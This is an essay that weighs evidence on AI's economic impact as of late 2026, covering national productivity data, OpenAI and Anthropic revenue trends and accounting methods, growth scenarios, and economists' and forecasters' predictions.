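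### Why gains on tasks may not reach the accounts

Many people still use AI for only a small part of their work. The executives in Yotzov's survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI lets someone do two hours of work in that time, it saves half an hour, or a little over 1% of a 40-hour week. That is a gain only if the person does something useful with the half hour. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates assume everyone does. But hours of use are becoming a poor measure, because a manager can now spend five minutes giving an agent a job that takes it all night.

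Spending is also low at most firms. The median firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, or about $300 per worker for a firm of the median size (118 employees).

Firms that want more from AI usually have to reorganise, which costs money before it brings any in. Soto and colleagues note that extending AI from a single task to a whole workflow often requires costly integration with a firm's own systems. Suppose a firm takes 5 of its 100 employees off their normal work for a year to connect AI to its records and train everyone else. Output falls by 5% while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 5%, even though the firm has built something of lasting value. If the new system then makes all 100 people 8% more productive, measured productivity rises 14% from its low point. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity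 J-curve.

Past technologies took decades to be widely adopted. Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee that American factories began switching from steam to electricity in the 1890s, but electricity didn't overtake steam until around 1920, and the switch wasn't complete until the 1940s. Much of the benefit depended on designing factories around electric motors, and owners had little reason to abandon a working steam plant.

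The J-curve explains how a valuable technology could look disappointing for years. But a technology that never pays off would also begin with high costs and small gains, so the early figures are consistent with both. It would be better evidence of AI's value if firms that reorganised early began to outperform similar firms that didn't.

Price cuts can also keep gains out of the statistics. For many services, statisticians estimate output from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to draft twice as many contracts and halves its price per contract, its revenue stays the same. Unless statisticians account for the lower price, they will record no increase in output.

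### The national figures

US output per hour has risen by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s, according to Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026). But the acceleration began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when investment in AI was still small compared with the economy. AI is therefore unlikely to have started it alone, though it could be helping to sustain it.

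In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that a few industries accounted for most of the pickup in U.S. productivity growth. Productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but differences in AI use explained little of the overall pickup.

Some estimates of AI's effect are larger. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024 (cited in Fortune, 2026). Fortune calls this modest next to overall productivity growth of 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, but it would be more than a quarter of the growth over those two years. The estimate is based on workers' own reports of how much time they save, which tend to be too high.

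The most thorough recent assessment is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026). They conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far. They think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but they still expect large and lasting effects on productivity eventually. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it covers little of the second half of the year.

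In October, the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reported that productivity in the sector, which includes software, media and telecoms, had grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. An effect should appear there first, since programmers were among the earliest heavy users of AI. But the sector makes up only about a twentieth of the US economy, so an extra 4 points of productivity growth there would add about 0.2 points nationally. Some of the increase may also come from selling AI rather than using it. Carollo and colleagues note that companies that make AI models already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output.

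## Whether lab revenue predicts an economy-wide transformation

National economic statistics show little effect from AI so far, but AI labs' revenue is growing severalfold each year. Some writers treat that growth as the best evidence that a transformation is coming. Their argument has three premises: revenue reflects real value to customers, it will keep growing quickly, and an AI industry of the resulting size would bring transformative growth.

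### The revenue record

| | Run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined |
|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | $105 billion |

These figures come from You and Bye at Epoch AI. The rise in 2026 is equivalent to an annual pace of 7.5x.

Growth has slowed since August. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI ended November at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target. The combined total is about $131 billion, which means revenue has been growing at a pace that would double or triple it in a year. The dates are too rough for a more exact estimate, and monthly growth varies a lot. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's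 run rate rose 14% in October alone, which would multiply it nearly fivefold if sustained for a year.

OpenAI says that it is still growing rapidly and that its run-rate revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud partners differently. Anthropic considers itself the seller, so it books the full price and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the seller on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, so it books only its own share, according to The Decoder. Semafor puts that share at 20 cents of each dollar. US accounting rules allow both methods.

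The difference caused some confusion in September, when news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected this to $50 billion. The higher figure was an attempt to show investors OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, so the correction did not reflect any lost sales. If OpenAI keeps 20% of all its partner sales, the $20 billion gap means that customers spend about $25 billion a year through partners.

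Switching to OpenAI's method would change Anthropic's figure less, cutting it by 6% to 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The two labs' combined run rate is therefore about $151 billion by Anthropic's method and about $125 billion by OpenAI's. The choice of method matters when comparing the companies, but it has little effect on growth rates as long as each lab keeps its method and its share of partner sales stays steady.

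### Whether revenue reflects real value

Schubert (2026) argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that paying customers are better judges of AI than investors, because people who use it every day can see whether it helps, while investors are betting on what it may become. Schubert therefore thinks the charge of hype is more convincing when made about share prices than about what users pay.

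Even daily users can misjudge whether AI helps them. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In a large firm, the manager who approves the spending may not use the tool, and most executives had seen no effect on sales per employee by January 2026. Repeated and growing purchases are better evidence of a benefit than a first purchase, which shows only that the buyer expects one.

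A more serious worry is that the labs sell below cost. If a customer pays $1 for a service that costs $2 to provide, the service is worth at least $1 to that customer, but perhaps not $2. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 for each dollar of revenue, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. Some of OpenAI's spending went to developing future models, so it may not be losing money on each answer it sells.

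Anthropic comes much closer to covering its costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the three months to June. It made a loss in the next quarter, when it spent about $1.03, including research, for each dollar of revenue. Since Anthropic now has the larger revenue, subsidised prices can't explain most of the labs' growth.

That could change as its computing bills arrive. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its current revenue. Its customers have made no similar commitment and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.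 If sales stopped growing, Anthropic could be in serious trouble even though its customers found the product worth the price.

AI can be useful even if investment in it is a bubble. Some of what Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic returns to them as payments for cloud computing, and Ehsan says this makes it hard to tell how much of the demand for cloud computing would exist without their investment. But this circular spending inflates the cloud companies' sales, not Anthropic's. It would inflate a lab's revenue only where the lab's customer is itself a start-up spending investors' money.

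Revenue also leaves out some of AI's value. Epoch AI's earlier revenue estimates covered only sales to outside customers, so they missed whatever Google gained by using its own models in its search engine. On the whole, the first premise holds up well. Customers probably get something worth roughly what they pay, though revenue doesn't measure any value beyond that.

### Whether growth will continue

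If the two labs' revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye more or less call this calculation "very naive" and don't offer it as a forecast. They use it to argue only that within six years, either revenue growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the economy.

A second path starts just as fast, but its growth rate halves each year, from 200% in the first year to 100% in the second and 50% in the third.

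| August of | Revenue triples every year | Growth halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| 2027 | $315 billion | $315 billion |
| 2028 | $945 billion | $630 billion |
| 2029 | $2.8 trillion | $945 billion |
| 2030 | $8.5 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2031 | $26 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 2032 | $77 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

On the slower path, revenue levels off near $1.5 trillion. By 2032, revenue on the faster path is more than fifty times as high as on the slower one. The two paths are identical for the first year, so even another tripling by August 2027 would not show which one the labs are on.

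The halving is only an illustration, but fast-growing software companies slow in a similar way. Josh You, replying to comments on Schubert's essay, quoted data from the investment firm ICONIQ that show their growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. If the labs' growth rate halved with each doubling, their revenue would rise by the same amount each year, about $210 billion, and reach roughly $1.4 trillion in 2032.

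OpenAI has slowed in roughly this way. Its run rate grew by about 280% in 2025 and by about 140% in the first eleven months of 2026. Anthropic has not slowed. It grew ninefold in 2025 and ninefold again in the first ten months of 2026. The combined trend has held up because Anthropic's growth made up for OpenAI's slowdown, and it now depends heavily on Anthropic.

Schubert thinks the burden of proof lies with those who expect a dramatic slowdown. In a reply, Yarrow Bouchard objects that a trend can't be extended without knowing its cause. Bouchard notes that a car won't pass the speed of light, even though extending its first few seconds of acceleration would predict that it will. Tesla once grew fast enough that it would have taken over the world economy if the growth had continued, but nobody expected it to. Bouchard also points out that professional investors have seen the same revenue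 charts, and that few of them expect AI to match people at most work soon.

You and Bye suggest that revenue can grow because existing AI spreads to more customers, which slows after a few years, or because AI gets better. If each new capability attracts new customers, it starts another wave of adoption, and growth can continue as long as such capabilities keep arriving. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's revenue from $28 million in 2022 to $1 billion a year in 2023. Growth then slowed, with revenue tripling in 2024. The next jump came when coding agents became good enough for regular use, around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

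This provides the explanation Bouchard demanded, but it doesn't establish how many waves are left. AI that can manage large projects or do most office work might start another. A better model doesn't always start one. OpenAI's revenue stayed flat after it released GPT-6.2, but some of that may reflect competition from Anthropic and Google, so it is weak evidence about the whole industry.

Many companies have slowed as they grew, while there have been only two AI waves to draw on. Schubert therefore seems to put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since one should expect growth to slow unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. The models are still improving, which is a decent reason to expect at least one or two more years of fast growth, but that is far short of six more triplings.

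### Whether a large AI industry means fast growth

Even if revenue keeps growing, its effect on GDP depends on how much extra output customers produce for each dollar they pay. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed in 2025 that the effect on GDP might be ten times lab revenue, but said it could be three or five times. The effect could also be close to zero where AI mostly replaces workers who then produce nothing else.

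With Greenblatt's multiple of ten, revenue of about $1.4 trillion in 2032 would raise world output by about an eighth. Spread over six years, that is about two percentage points of extra growth a year, which would be a very large effect for one technology but not transformative growth. On the tripling path, the same multiple gives transformative growth before the end of the decade.

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth of 10% or more is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They are not sceptical about the technology, and they expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding. They also accept that textbook growth theory allows double-digit growth, because machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour that normally limits output. But they argue that it would take five things at once:

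1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates. If paperwork becomes nearly free, households may spend the savings on housing or nursing, where output grows slowly.
3. Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it. Workers who have lost their wages may not be able to buy much.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
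5. AI automates research and development, so technology itself improves explosively.

Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4% to 5% a year as a more reasonable baseline, but do not call it a forecast. An economy growing 4.7% a year doubles in fifteen years, while one growing 16.6% a year expands tenfold in fifteen years and a hundredfold in thirty. They have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033, so they could win even if growth reached 12%.

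The list may make double-digit growth look less likely than it is, because the five conditions are linked. AI that could automate research would probably also automate other work faster. The fifth condition may not be necessary, since in their own account of the textbook model, replacing labour with machines is what removes the limit on growth. The second condition is harder to avoid.

How much GDP rises when AI automates some tasks depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Conversable Economist (2026) reports an example from the economist Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. A standard production function gives that result when the elasticity is about 0.2. The same calculation gives a gain of 100% at an elasticity of 0.5,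 which Korinek and colleagues assume, and 190% at about 0.6, the default in a model from Epoch AI.

If the whole gain arrived within ten years, those figures would mean extra growth of about 2%, 7% and 11% a year. Jones expects such changes to take a few decades, which would make all three annual rates much smaller. Epoch AI's full model projects much faster growth, which may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Small differences in a number that nobody has measured well can therefore determine whether the same AI transforms the economy or only improves it.

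### What experts forecast

Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public to forecast annual US growth in the late 2040s. The table shows each group's median forecast.

| Group | People who answered | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
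| Economists | 64 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 47 | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 35 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 261 | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts for 2030 were almost identical, at 2.4% to 2.5%. Karger and colleagues summarise the experts' forecast under rapid progress as growth of around 4%. In that scenario, the experts would also expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or around 10 million lost jobs.

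The AI specialists were more optimistic than the economists, but few of them expected transformative growth. In their typical forecast under rapid progress, there was a one in ten chance that growth would exceed 9.3%. Some forecasts were well above 10%. The sample of AI specialists is small, and people who volunteer for a survey that takes about eight hours may not be typical.

Given the finding that experts disagree mainly about AI's economic effects, and less about its pace, new test results would not settle the dispute. Revenue is somewhat better evidence because it at least shows that AI is being used.

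Schubert doubts that the respondents fully absorbed the rapid scenario. In that scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerk by 2030, robots can help in any home or factory, and all this costs no more than human labour. Growth of 3.5% looks low for that world. Schubert adds that most economists have not thought much about AI and growth, so their forecasts deserve less trust than a climate scientist's forecast of warming.

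Inattention can't be the whole explanation, though. Respondents gave reasons for their caution, including slow adoption, ageing populations and shortages of infrastructure. Moll and Imas have thought about the question at length and still expect 4% to 5% as their baseline, about twice the survey's overall forecast. Economists who take rapid AI progress seriously may therefore forecast growth above the survey median but still well below 10%.

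### Whether revenue can date AI's capabilities

Some forecasters use revenue to estimate when AI will reach a given ability. Greenblatt used it to estimate economic impact. He started from $10 billion of US revenue in 2025 and assumed that it would triple each year. If each dollar of revenue corresponded to ten dollars of GDP, AI would account for a fifth of the US economy when revenue reached $600 billion, in 2029. He gave this roughly a 35% chance before 2030.

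Greenblatt doesn't much like the method. He expects revenue growth to slow, perhaps because investment or chip production runs out, and he thinks the calculation shows only that very short timelines are plausible, not that long ones can be ruled out.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when AI will be so good at programming that a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Its forecasters give revenue some weight but prefer to extend trends in what AI can do, because revenue trends change often and nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to human-level AI. A lab could earn a trillion dollars from programming and customer service with systems that fail at most other work. The group's mid-2026 update, which drew on revenue among other evidence, moved its expected dates only slightly earlier.

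Revenue could also lag behind capability. Labs have a limited number of chips, and a chip that is running experiments can't also serve customers. If AI became good at AI research, a lab might earn more in the long run by keeping its best model to itself. That model could help build a better one, which could help build the next, before most firms had connected even the older systems to their records. A lab that moved half its chips from customers to research might report flat revenue while its models improved faster than ever.
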